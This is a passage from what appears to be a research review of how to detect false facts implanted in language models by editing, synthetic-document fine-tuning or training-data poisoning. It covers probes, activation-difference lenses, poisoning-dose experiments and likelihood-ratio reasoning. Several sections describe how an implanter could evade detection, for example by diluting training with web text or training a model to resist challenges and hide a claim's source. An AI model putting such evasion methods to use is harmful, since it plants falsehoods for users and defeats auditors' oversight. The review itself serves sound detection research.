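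The probe could tell the first group from the last with more than 90% accuracy on aliases it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was about 80% when the aliases were phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse", and about 85% in Llama 3.1 8B trained with low-rank adapters. Groups that appeared close together in training were harder to separate.

Confidence doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers chose examples so that the early and late groups matched on measures such as the model's certainty about its next token. At most positions in the question, the probe still did about as well as it did on random samples of the same size. Training order could therefore give a tester new information even after they have matched facts on first-answer confidence.

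The signal mostly reflects how recently the model was trained on the material. Retraining on an early group moved that group to the "recent" end, and thirty more passes through all six groups mixed together reduced accuracy to about 63%. Fine-tuning a model on ordinary cookery books might therefore make its genuine knowledge of cakes look new, and an attacker could make an implant look older by adding some mixed training afterwards.

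The 90% figure is also a poor guide to the cake claim, because it applies to names that were new to the model, whereas cakes appear throughout pretraining and only the temperature is new. In a separate experiment closer to the cake case, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every alias in two training stages, with different questions about it in each, then tested whether a probe could identify which stage a question came from. Accuracy was only about 60%, and it fell to chance after mixed training. None of the experiments compared fine-tuning with pretraining, which is the comparison a tester would need.

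### Counting words for falsehood

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, improves on the logit lens by first estimating how the later layers would transform a vector from the middle of the model:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

J_ℓ is the estimated transformation from layer ℓ to the last layer, norm is the model's usual final rescaling, and W_U gives the token scores, as before.

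*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses the lens to check whether a model internally represents a claim as false while answering as if it were true. The researchers fitted the lens to Qwen3-8B with 24 general texts. At each token, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms such as "wrong", "mistaken" and "fake", then averaged the count over layers 16 to 28. The table shows the average counts when the model has just read a fact in its system prompt. "Hybrid" is the model trained to accept whatever its prompt states.

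| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF | The false fact it learned | 0.006 |
| SDF | False facts that other SDF models learned | 0.324 |
| Hybrid | True | 0.010 |
| Hybrid | False | 0.013 |

The lens works well on the original model, where a false claim brings up about one falsity word for every two readings and a true claim brings up almost none. But in an SDF model, the implanted claim brings up no more falsity words than a true fact does in the original. A tester who has only the suspect model would therefore learn nothing from a count near zero. A tester who also has the original could see the count fall from around 0.5 per reading to almost nothing, but could find the implant more easily by asking both models how hot the oven should be.

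The study also compared the count with how the models responded to pushback, using 80 facts and four conversations about each. The original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the hybrid and 55% for the hybrid with further reward-based training. So the models with low counts kept asserting the false facts more often. Within the hybrid, however, the count didn't predict which facts the model would keep asserting (the correlation was 0.03). After the reward-based training, the count was a moderate predictor (the correlation was −0.37), and the model kept asserting a fact less often when there were more falsity words.

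A count can also be low because training made falsity words rarer for false statements in general. When the researchers placed ordinary false statements in the system prompt without the tag that marks facts to be accepted, the original model's count was 1.74, but the trained models' counts were between 0.31 and 0.34. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same overall results, so the drop doesn't come from using a lens made for a different model.

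### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A tester who has the model from both before and after fine-tuning can look for what changed without knowing which fact to ask about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on one subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text.

Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows.

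1. Run both models on 10,000 random web texts and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the earlier model's activations from the later one's, and average over the texts. This gives one difference vector for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each vector into words, either with the logit lens or with Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token and reads off what it repeats.
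4. Add the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests, and see what it starts to write about.

In a Gemma model with the cake implant, Patchscope produced words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a cake-baking method instead.

To measure how much this reveals, the researchers gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. Twenty were SDF models, and the rest had been trained on other things, such as risky financial advice or a word-guessing game. A second language model graded the agent's answers.

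| What the agent had | Identified the broad subject | Gave most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Difference results and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Difference results only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to both models, no difference results | 39% | 1% |

The method is much better at finding the subject than the claim. A tester might learn from it that somebody trained the model on baking, but would then have to ask about pans and ovens to find the 450°F claim. The method worked about as well when the earlier version was the model from before chat training, which helps if the tester can't get the version from just before the implant.

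But mixing ordinary web text into the training documents largely defeats it. The shift seems to arise because every document shares a subject, so training rewards a constant bias toward that subject. In tests by Minder and colleagues, even one page of web text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With one page per document, the proportion Slocum and colleagues use as standard, no agent's average grade exceeded the grade for naming the broad subject. The mixture also weakened the implants, severely in a small Llama model but much less in the other two. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into an assistant left little or no trace, so an implant hidden among many other subjects may be hard to detect.

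Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, look for a more specific difference. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features from the activations of two models, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. If a feature's vector is much longer in the fine-tuned model, the feature probably belongs to the new training. Ordinary crosscoders tend to overlook small changes, because features common to both models explain most of the activations. Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of the dictionary for differences and adds a penalty:

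L = ‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base)z‖²

Here a and b are the earlier and later models' activations, W_ft and W_base hold the feature vectors for the two models, and z records which of the reserved features are active. The penalty is small only if those features can explain the difference between the models. Training uses about 200 million tokens, including both models' answers to general prompts.

The method identified the training in all ten models tested, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder. Two of the ten were Llama models with SDF facts, one about cakes and the other about the Kansas abortion vote, and a single feature explained most of the change in each. The text that most strongly activated the cake feature contained "450" as well as "butter" and "freezing", so the method can reveal the claim as well as its subject. Adding the feature to the original model made it agree that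 professional bakers preheat to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before.

The "450" is less impressive because the researchers normally trained the crosscoder on data that included the fine-tuning documents, which a tester wouldn't have. They report that leaving these documents out didn't qualitatively change the results. It would also be good to test the method on models whose training mixed in one web page per document.

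To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model. The two vectors for each feature were almost equally long, so no feature stood out. This shows that the method doesn't find differences between identical models, but a real suspect model will usually have had some innocent fine-tuning, which this check doesn't cover. A better control is the model from the matched test set that was trained on 40,000 documents giving the true temperature, 350°F. It should also produce a cake feature, so only the feature's content or the model's answers would show that the other set of documents was false.

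### What each test needs and what it misses

| Test | Access needed | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Chat | Edits tied to the subject's name | Facts in a prompt; most facts from documents |
| Consequences | Chat | Edits that changed only one association | Facts from documents, and edits whose consequences the implanter also edited |
| Disputing the answer | Chat | Facts in an ordinary prompt; some edits | Plausible facts from documents |
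| Edit classifier | Probabilities or activations, plus an original model to practise on | ROME and MEMIT edits | MALMEN edits to unfamiliar kinds of fact; untested on documents |
| Removing the largest pieces of a matrix | Weights | ROME edits, by bringing back the old answer | Over a third of old answers in Qwen2.5 |
| Standard truth probe | Activations | Some egregious falsehoods | Most facts from documents or prompts; all implanted truths |
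| Adversarial truth probe | Activations, and a copy to fine-tune with known implants | Most implanted falsehoods | Events after the cutoff and many before it |
| Training-order probe | Activations, and examples the model learned at known times | Names that first appeared in late fine-tuning | Most new facts about familiar subjects |
| Falsity-word count | Activations | False claims in a prompt that the model doesn't accept | Facts the model learned from documents |
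| Activation Difference Lens | Activations of both versions | The subject of narrow training | Training mixed with enough ordinary text |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations of both versions, and a long training run | The subject, and sometimes the claim | Whether the training was deliberate or innocent |

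## Facts planted by poisoning the training data

Model editing changes a few matrices, and SDF adds a separate stage of training, so a tester can look for traces of either. Poisoned pretraining data may leave neither trace, because the model trains on the planted recipes among true ones and learns from both in the same way. The tester also has no earlier, clean version of the model to compare it with.

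Suppose a recipe site prints 450°F on several hundred pages. In one case the cause is a faulty conversion from Celsius, and in the other an attacker wrote exactly the same pages. If everything else about the training is identical, the two models have identical weights, and no question or probe can tell them apart. Yet the first model has made a natural error and the second has an implanted fact. In the terms of the earlier comparison,

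h(false, learned) − h(false, implanted) = 0

A test can detect poisoning only if planted text differs from ordinary mistaken text, for instance by being more repetitive.

A poisoned claim of this kind reaches every user who asks about cakes. Other poisoning creates a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The best-known figure on poisoning is for backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text the models were trained on. That number may not apply to false claims, because true recipes in the training data compete with a false claim about cakes, while clean text rarely contradicts a made-up trigger phrase.

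### Planted claims and later training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether claims planted in pretraining outlast the training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The planted claims covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons. The factual claims were always false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The researchers then trained the models on unpoisoned example answers and human preferences.

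The finished assistants still favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the 7-billion-parameter model answered no and made up an area for each state. But the researchers tested only new wordings of the same comparisons, and measured only whether the planted answer was more probable than its alternative. They also filled 100 million tokens with at most 4,000 distinct exchanges, so the models must have read each one many times.

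*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reused three of the product comparisons, including Citroën over Renault, and found that the planted preferences persisted much less. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned models preferred the planted side than clean models did, before and after instruction tuning (training on example conversations).

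| Share of tokens poisoned | 65 million parameters: before → after | 1.3 billion parameters: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 → +1.8 | +11.2 → +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +9.5 → +5.5 | +18.7 → +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +18.6 → +7.4 | +19.0 → +2.6 |

In the larger model, using a hundred times more poisoned data made almost no difference to what survived. This result may not apply to facts, because conversations that teach an assistant to be even-handed about car brands don't necessarily teach it anything about mountains.

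The lower doses are probably more realistic. Graf and colleagues estimate that planted text could enter a training set through about 0.13% of crawled web pages. But their planted passages averaged under 40 words, so the share of tokens would be much smaller.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning* (2025) describes an experiment at the lowest of these doses. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation led to 4.8% more harmful content. That figure doesn't show whether the model believed any particular false claim. The researchers also checked medical answers against a database of known biomedical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This kind of check can detect a false claim but can't determine whether someone planted it.

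### How much true text the claim competes with

The share of the whole training set is probably a poor measure of dose for a fact. A page about football does nothing to contradict a false oven temperature. A better measure might be

q = statements of the planted claim / all statements about the same point

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied q directly during continued pretraining, which developers use to update a finished model with newer text. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text covering only 52 well-established facts, each paired with a plausible wrong answer. For example, one wrong answer replaced a hockey puck with a ball. The passages imitated encyclopedias, news, forums, social media and academic writing.

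| Passages that give the wrong answer | Replies that give the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

The abstract gives a figure above 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results support that only from 90% upwards. The share of replies that matched neither answer mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so the wrong answer mainly replaced the right one rather than making the models less certain.

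To follow the change during training, the researchers calculated

ΔLL = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)

at a series of checkpoints. A positive value means the model prefers the truth. The preference often stayed much the same for a long time and then switched quickly. With only false passages, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

They also used the logit lens to compare the two answers at each layer. At doses of 50% or more, the average preference for the truth collapsed in the late layers, about 25 to 36, though one fact switched as early as layer 9. Copying a late-layer vector from the clean model into the poisoned one restored the preference for the truth in up to 56.8% of cases. This result locates the change, but it doesn't show that the poisoned model still held the old fact, because the copied vector could have supplied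 the true answer.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, also varied the balance of true and false statements. They trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. Two small Qwen models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of cases after training on 500 false statements and 465 true ones (52% false), and in every case with 1,000 false statements (68% false).

Neither experiment counts the true statements in the original pretraining data, which evidently offered little protection against the newer text. A claim planted in the original data wouldn't have the advantage of coming last in training.

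If q matters, obscure facts should be easier to poison, because fewer true pages compete with the planted ones. In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on passages that were accurate except for one altered detail. After 200 such samples, errors about that detail rose by 34.9 percentage points for well-known subjects and 53.6 for obscure ones, though these figures include every wrong answer, not just the planted one. The pattern held when unrelated clean text outnumbered the poison by 99 to 1, as one would expect if only text about the same detail competes. Churina and colleagues found the opposite, with larger shifts for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones, but they tested only 52 facts.

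Obscure facts are also the hardest to judge, because when challenged, a model may abandon genuine ones, such as a village mayor's name, as easily as implanted ones.

### Whether poisoned facts affect other answers

Tian and Rizoiu used a game to test the consequences of a planted fact. A board shows eight cities, including a country's true capital and the planted one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then turns the answers into a choice of city and can correct one wrong answer. They also trained a control model on the same number of statements, with the true capital in place of the false one.

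The table shows four of the eight models, after 1,000 planted statements per country.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Game leads to the false capital | Game leads to the true capital | Control: game leads to the true capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 21.3% | 34.4% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 13.4% | 61.7% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 2.8% | 88.4% | 95.8% |
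| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 2.7% | 96.1% | 99.4% |

Qwen3.5 almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but its answers in the game pointed to the true one 96% of the time. Consequence questions would have easily exposed this poisoning, largely because the false statements in the training text came in only five sentence patterns. SDF models trained on paraphrases of a single description had the same weakness.

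The experiment uses implanted true facts as a control, which few others do. But the model had already learned those capitals in pretraining, so the gap between the last two columns measures the effect of a claim being false at least as much as the effect of it being implanted.

Letting the model write out an intermediate step can hide the weakness. The researchers asked three poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter models 231 questions, such as which currency is used in a country's capital. The models gave the answer that fitted the false capital 63 times when they had to name the capital first, but only once when they had to reply with the answer alone. Asked about Chile, one model named Berlin and then the euro in the first format, but gave the Chilean peso in the second. Disagreement between the two formats can therefore point to an implant.

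Real misinformation is less clear-cut than a swapped capital. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on text that included passages from these posts (1.76% of the total), then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

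The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183. A tester who searched for the number would have missed the other 8 false accounts, so testers need to decide beforehand which part of a claim counts as the fact.

Poisoning can also disturb facts that nobody targeted. When Peng and colleagues raised the error rate on facts about the chip maker Nvidia by about 42 percentage points, the error rate for its competitor AMD rose by around 15 points. The spread was much smaller for obscure subjects. A cluster of errors around a famous subject might be a warning sign, although standard benchmarks would barely show it. At 200 samples, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a broad knowledge test had fallen only from 68.3 to 67.6.

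### Nobody has run the dispute

| Study | Did anyone ask for consequences? | Did anyone dispute the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No |
| Graf and colleagues | No | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Only by checking related subjects | No |
| Churina and colleagues | Only through general reasoning tests | No, but they asked models to justify false answers |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Yes | No, but they supplied correct information |

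The models' justifications are weak evidence of belief. Early in training, the poisoned Qwen models gave coherent but false reasons, such as that helium has four protons. After about 1,000 steps, they still gave the false answer, but their explanations became repetitive and fragmented. This looks more like general damage from narrow training than doubt about the claim.

Supplying correct information is closer to a challenge. When the prompt explained the legal categories in the bushfire case, none of the model's 12 answers still included the claim of arson arrests. But SDF models also changed their answers when given evidence, and so did unmodified models when the evidence was false. Without testing whether false evidence would also change the poisoned model's correct answers, the 12 answers don't show that the poisoned claim was weaker than genuine knowledge.

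Based on the SDF results, a plausible poisoned claim learned from varied documents should withstand doubt and debate about as well as a genuine fact, while a claim that contradicts basic science should hold up less well. This prediction is uncertain because poisoning differs from SDF in three ways.

SDF is usually the last stage of training, whereas a poisoned model goes on to learn from a lot of other text. Results from Graf and colleagues suggest that this later training weakens a planted preference, but it doesn't necessarily remove a planted fact. After Tian and Rizoiu gave poisoned Qwen models 2,048 more updates on geography text that left out the affected countries, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

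Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web pages into their training data, but they didn't choose those pages to support the true oven temperature, 350°F. A poisoned pretraining set contains both planted and true recipes. The model may learn both answers, and a challenge could then bring out the true one even if the model had never believed it alone. That would look like an edited fact reverting, but an honest error could behave the same way if the training data also contained the truth.

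Zhang and colleagues repeated a small set of dialogues, and the false capitals were stated in only five patterns. Both sets of text are far less varied than 40,000 synthetic documents, so the poisoned facts in these experiments may be easier to expose than facts planted by a more careful attacker. The amount of text needed is not a great obstacle, since the 20 million tokens typical of SDF would make up 0.0002% of a 10-trillion-token training set. However, we don't know whether they would have the same effect when diluted that much.

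Pretraining a model from scratch would allow a cleaner test than any of these, because the researchers could control which pages teach each fact. They could plant truths and falsehoods, leave some naturally occurring errors in place, match all three groups by number of pages and by q, and then dispute every answer in the same words. Graf and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model in roughly nine hours on four computing nodes, so the amount of computing is manageable. However, small models tend to abandon almost any answer under pressure, which could hide a difference that would appear in a larger model.

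## Turning the test results into a verdict

Suppose a model says that cakes bake at 450°F and drops the claim as soon as the tester objects. To judge how likely it is that somebody implanted the claim, the tester needs to know how often models drop implanted facts after that objection and how often they drop genuine ones. The tester also needs an estimate of how common implanted facts are.

### One failed challenge

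The *true positive rate* is the share of implanted facts that give way to a challenge, and the *false positive rate* is the share of genuine facts that do. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*:

LR = P(gives way | implanted) / P(gives way | genuine)

The rule for using it works with odds. A probability of p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so a probability of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. Then

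posterior odds = prior odds × LR

where the prior odds describe the tester's estimate before the challenge and the posterior odds describe it afterwards.

When Ma and colleagues expressed doubt about facts edited into Llama 2 7B with MEMIT, the model abandoned 75.8% of them. They didn't challenge matched genuine facts with the same messages, so the false positive rate of 20% used here is an assumption. The likelihood ratio is then 75.8 / 20 = 3.79. If one fact in 1,000 is an implant, a single failure raises the odds that the fact was implanted from 1:999 to 3.79:999, a probability of about 0.4%.

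The figure is so low because genuine facts far outnumber implants. Out of 100,000 facts, 100 are implants, and about 76 of those fail the test. But 20% of the 99,900 genuine facts, or 19,980, also fail. A tester who called every failing fact an implant would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

If the model holds firm, the likelihood ratio under the same assumptions is 24.2 / 80 = 0.30, which lowers the probability that the fact was implanted from 0.1% to 0.03%.

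The result depends heavily on how likely an implant already seemed from other evidence. The same failure would raise a 1 in 10 chance of an implant to 30%, and an even chance to 79%. A challenge is therefore much more useful for checking a claim already under suspicion than for searching through everything a model knows.

### Why the ratio has to be measured again for each model

The verdict depends heavily on the assumed 20% false positive rate. The table keeps the 75.8% but replaces the 20% with rates from Saadat and Nemzer, who challenged correct answers to maths and reasoning questions.

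| Source of the false positive rate | Rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an implant after one failure, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, "Are you sure?" | 1.2% | 64 | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, "You are wrong!" | 8.3% | 9.2 | 0.9% |
| Assumed | 20% | 3.8 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.2, "Are you sure?" | 54% | 1.4 | 0.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, "You are wrong!" | 71% | 1.1 | 0.11% |

These rows combine different models and kinds of question, so they show only how much the baseline matters. None of them is a real likelihood ratio for any model.

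The true positive rate also varies. In Llama 2 13B, MEMIT's edits gave way only 41.3% of the time, which would cut the ratio to 2.1. In HalluEditBench's ten-turn test, Huang and colleagues found that facts edited with MEMIT and ROME stayed about equally firm from turn to turn in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so the ratio for those models could be close to 1.

The verdict also depends on what counts as giving way. Only 33.9% of the MEMIT edits returned to the old answer. A tester who counts only switches from 450°F to 350°F has to divide that figure by the share of genuine facts that switch to one rival answer chosen in advance. If that share were 5%, the ratio would be 6.8, so the stricter definition would catch fewer implants but give stronger evidence about each one it caught. *The Anatomy of an Edit* reuses the two doubt messages from Ma and colleagues but defines a separate score for each,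 so a tester can set aside the score for the message with the scripted apology.

The verdict also depends on how a fact might have been implanted. If the model abandons a plausible fact from synthetic documents (SDF) as often as it abandons genuine facts, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of such tests will change the odds. If half of the possible implants were facts of this kind and half were MEMIT edits, the true positive rate in the example would be 47.9% and the ratio 2.4. If the model then kept asserting a fact when challenged, that fact would be less likely to be an edit, but the result wouldn't help the tester distinguish a genuine fact from one implanted through documents.

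### Several tests on the same fact

If five tests were independent, the tester could multiply their ratios. Five failures would give a combined ratio of 3.79⁵, or about 782, and raise the probability from 0.1% to about 44%.

But the tests aren't independent, because a fact that the model barely learned tends to fail all of them. Suppose that 20% of genuine facts are weak and give way 80% of the time, while the rest give way 5% of the time. The average is still 20%. Suppose also that 80% of implants give way 90% of the time and the rest 19% of the time, which keeps their average at 75.8%. Then

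P(five failures | implanted) ≈ 0.8 × 0.9⁵ = 0.472

P(five failures | genuine) ≈ 0.2 × 0.8⁵ = 0.066

The ratio for all five failures together is 7.2, which raises the probability to 0.7% instead of 44%. These splits are invented, but they show how much assuming independence can exaggerate the evidence. Matching controls on confidence and popularity helps because it removes some of the variation in firmness.

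It is safer to run all five tests on every control and count how many fail all five. The number of controls then limits how strong the evidence can be. If none of 97 genuine facts fails all five tests, the true rate could still be about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Even if every implanted fact failed all five, the tester could be confident only that implanted facts fail at least 33 or so times as often as genuine ones. That would raise a 0.1% prior probability that a fact was implanted to about 3%. Raising it to 50% would take about 3,000 genuine facts, with none failing all five tests.

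Repeating a challenge until the model gives way is a particularly bad way to combine tests. In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, Cai (2026) tried to persuade DeepSeek-Chat of false answers to 50 factual questions, making eight attempts per question in separate conversations with tactics such as invented evidence and appeals to experts. With randomly chosen tactics, the unedited model gave the false answer at least once for 48 of the 50 questions, and more elaborate strategies succeeded on 45 to 47. If even one false answer in eight random attempts counted as a sign of implantation, the false positive rate would be 96% and the likelihood ratio at most 1.04.

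### An order of testing, with stopping rules

The sequence below starts with the cheapest tests. Its thresholds are reasonable starting points rather than values established by experiment.

1. **Set the rules.** Before challenging anything, write down the prior probability, the wording of each test and what counts as giving way.
2. **Check that there is a settled answer.** Ask for the temperature in 20 fresh conversations. If 450°F appears in fewer than 15, stop, because there is no stable answer to dispute.
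3. **Challenge the controls.** If more than half of the genuine facts give way under every wording, stop using plain doubt. Its ratio can't exceed 2, even if every implant fails.
4. **Challenge the suspect fact.** Dispute 450°F in 20 fresh conversations and compare its hold rate with those of the controls. Count the 20 conversations as a single test.
5. **Test rewordings and consequences**, whatever the result of step 4. A fact can hold under doubt and still have no effect on related answers.
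6. **Ask the model to find an error** in a text that recommends 450°F, and in texts that state the controls correctly.
7. **Compare the whole pattern.** Count the genuine controls whose results look at least as suspicious. If more than one in ten do, stop and report no useful evidence of implantation, since the ratio can't exceed 10. If very few do, examine the weights or an earlier version of the model. Without that access, report a probability together with the assumed prior and the uncertainty in the ratio.

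The controls have to go through the same steps under the same stopping rules. If the tester keeps adding tests until the suspect fact fails but gives each control only one test, the estimated false positive rate will be much too low.

*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* reports damage that didn't lower accuracy. A heavily edited model therefore still needs its controls run on an unedited copy, even if its benchmark scores are normal.

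### What different patterns suggest

The full set of results can point to a method of implantation, which matters because each method calls for different follow-up tests.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident but easily reversed: nearly certain at first, then gives way while equally confident controls hold | An edit by a method such as ROME or MEMIT | A phrase the model memorized from much-repeated text; a challenge that names the old answer |
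| Firm but isolated: survives doubt, but related answers still fit 350°F | Narrow fine-tuning or poisoning with a few repeated sentences; an edit in a model that holds its edits well | A genuine fact learned by rote; trouble combining any two facts |
| Firm and well connected: survives doubt and affects recipes, code and estimates | Genuine knowledge, or SDF with varied documents | An honest error that many web pages repeat |
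| Widely used but dropped at the first objection | A claim in the system prompt | A model that agrees with nearly every user |
| Firm under doubt, but the model calls it false when asked to find an error | An implant that contradicts basic knowledge | A model that assumes any text it is asked to correct must be wrong |
| Hesitant, easily dropped and isolated | A failed implant | An obscure genuine fact, such as the name of a village's mayor |

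In the first row, memorized text becomes a less likely explanation if the model also gives "450" as a cake's cooling time. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* found this kind of misplaced answer in edited models.

Testers are most likely to misread the results when a fact is firm and well connected, because it appears to pass. Slocum and colleagues deliberately produced this pattern with most of the plausible facts they implanted through SDF. The pattern makes a simple edit less likely, but it barely changes the relative odds of genuine knowledge and SDF.

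None of these patterns has a measured likelihood ratio. Calculating one would require running every test on the same matched set of implanted and genuine facts, which no experiment has yet done.

### Errors by the model that scores the answers

Challenges produce thousands of replies, so researchers usually have another language model judge them. Its mistakes change the likelihood ratio. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers. Applied to this test, *sensitivity* (q₁) is the share of replies that really gave way which the judge marks as giving way, and *specificity* (q₀) is the share of replies that held which it marks as holding. If θ is the true rate of giving way,

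observed rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

One of their examples uses a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. With that judge, the 75.8% for edited facts would hardly change, at 75.5%, but the assumed 20% for genuine facts would appear as 42%. The ratio would fall from 3.79 to 1.80. Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

θ = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

People have to label some of the replies to estimate q₀ and q₁. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with this judge and an observed rate of 30%, about 200 labelled replies would narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points if there are very many unlabelled replies.

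The tester should label replies about implanted and genuine facts separately, because a judge may score one group more accurately than the other. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. The denominator in the correction, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could therefore produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better. Comparing an edited model with its unedited copy carries the same risk.

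For *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026), members of the research team scored 200 replies from an edited Llama 3.1 model and agreed closely with the judge, GPT-4.1. But those replies answered plain questions, and replies to a challenge are often harder to score because the model may apologise, qualify its answer and then repeat it. Cai's experiment has a different weakness, since DeepSeek-Chat was the persuader, the model under test and the judge. When tactics were chosen at random, the judge classed 15% of the false answers as mere compliance, such as an answer given "in this hypothetical scenario". A tester shouldn't count those answers as giving up a fact.

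Discarding unclear replies can throw away the best evidence. Suppose 100 challenges to each kind of fact had these results:

| Reply | Implanted | Genuine | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer | 40 | 70 | 0.57 |
| Switches to another answer | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Unclear | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |

If the tester drops the unclear replies, the model abandons 33% of the remaining implanted answers and 22% of the remaining genuine ones, a ratio of 1.5. But in these invented figures, an unclear reply is the strongest sign of an implant.

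Real implants could well behave this way. Under Slocum and colleagues' judge prompt, which *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reuses, a reply counts as ambiguous if it contains invented details that fit neither the true nor the false version. Edited models often invented such details in Ma and colleagues' chats. A tester should therefore count "unclear" as a separate result with its own ratio.

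### An implanter who trains against the test

All these ratios assume that the implanter didn't prepare for the test. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* shows how an implanter might prepare, although its aim was to build better models for safety research. The researchers rewarded a model only when it acted on a false fact without naming the prompt as the source in its answer or reasoning.

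The habit of using a fact without citing the prompt carried over to material that the training hadn't included. Before the reward training, the share of Qwen3-8B's replies that did this fell from 77% to about 40% when the researchers rewrote facts as news articles or policy documents. After the training, the share stayed at 69% or above in every format. The researchers warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the source without believing the fact any more than before, and that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust.

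They didn't reward the model for withstanding pushback, but someone implanting a fact could. Huang, Kwak and An fine-tuned models to resist persuasion, using examples where the models had given way. GPT-4o-mini then resisted persuasion 98.6% of the time, and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%. The method failed on Llama models, which stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures.

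If, after such training, the model abandoned 450°F only 10% of the time, compared with 20% for genuine facts, the likelihood ratio for abandoning a claim would be 0.5. Abandoning it would then be evidence *against* implantation, and a tester still using 3.79 would move the odds in the wrong direction.

If an implanter trained the model to defend only the cake claim, the model might defend it suspiciously firmly compared with the controls. Training the model to defend many facts would hide that difference. Developers also have good reasons to do this, since users want assistants that don't abandon correct answers. A model that resists every challenge therefore isn't suspicious in itself.

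An implanter can train a model to pass the published tests. A tester can make this harder by keeping some questions private and by asking about consequences the implanter is unlikely to have anticipated. The tester should also measure the true positive rate partly on practice implants trained to survive the published tests. Otherwise, the resulting likelihood ratio applies only to implanters who did not try to avoid detection.

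## Whether the same weakness could reveal a backdoor

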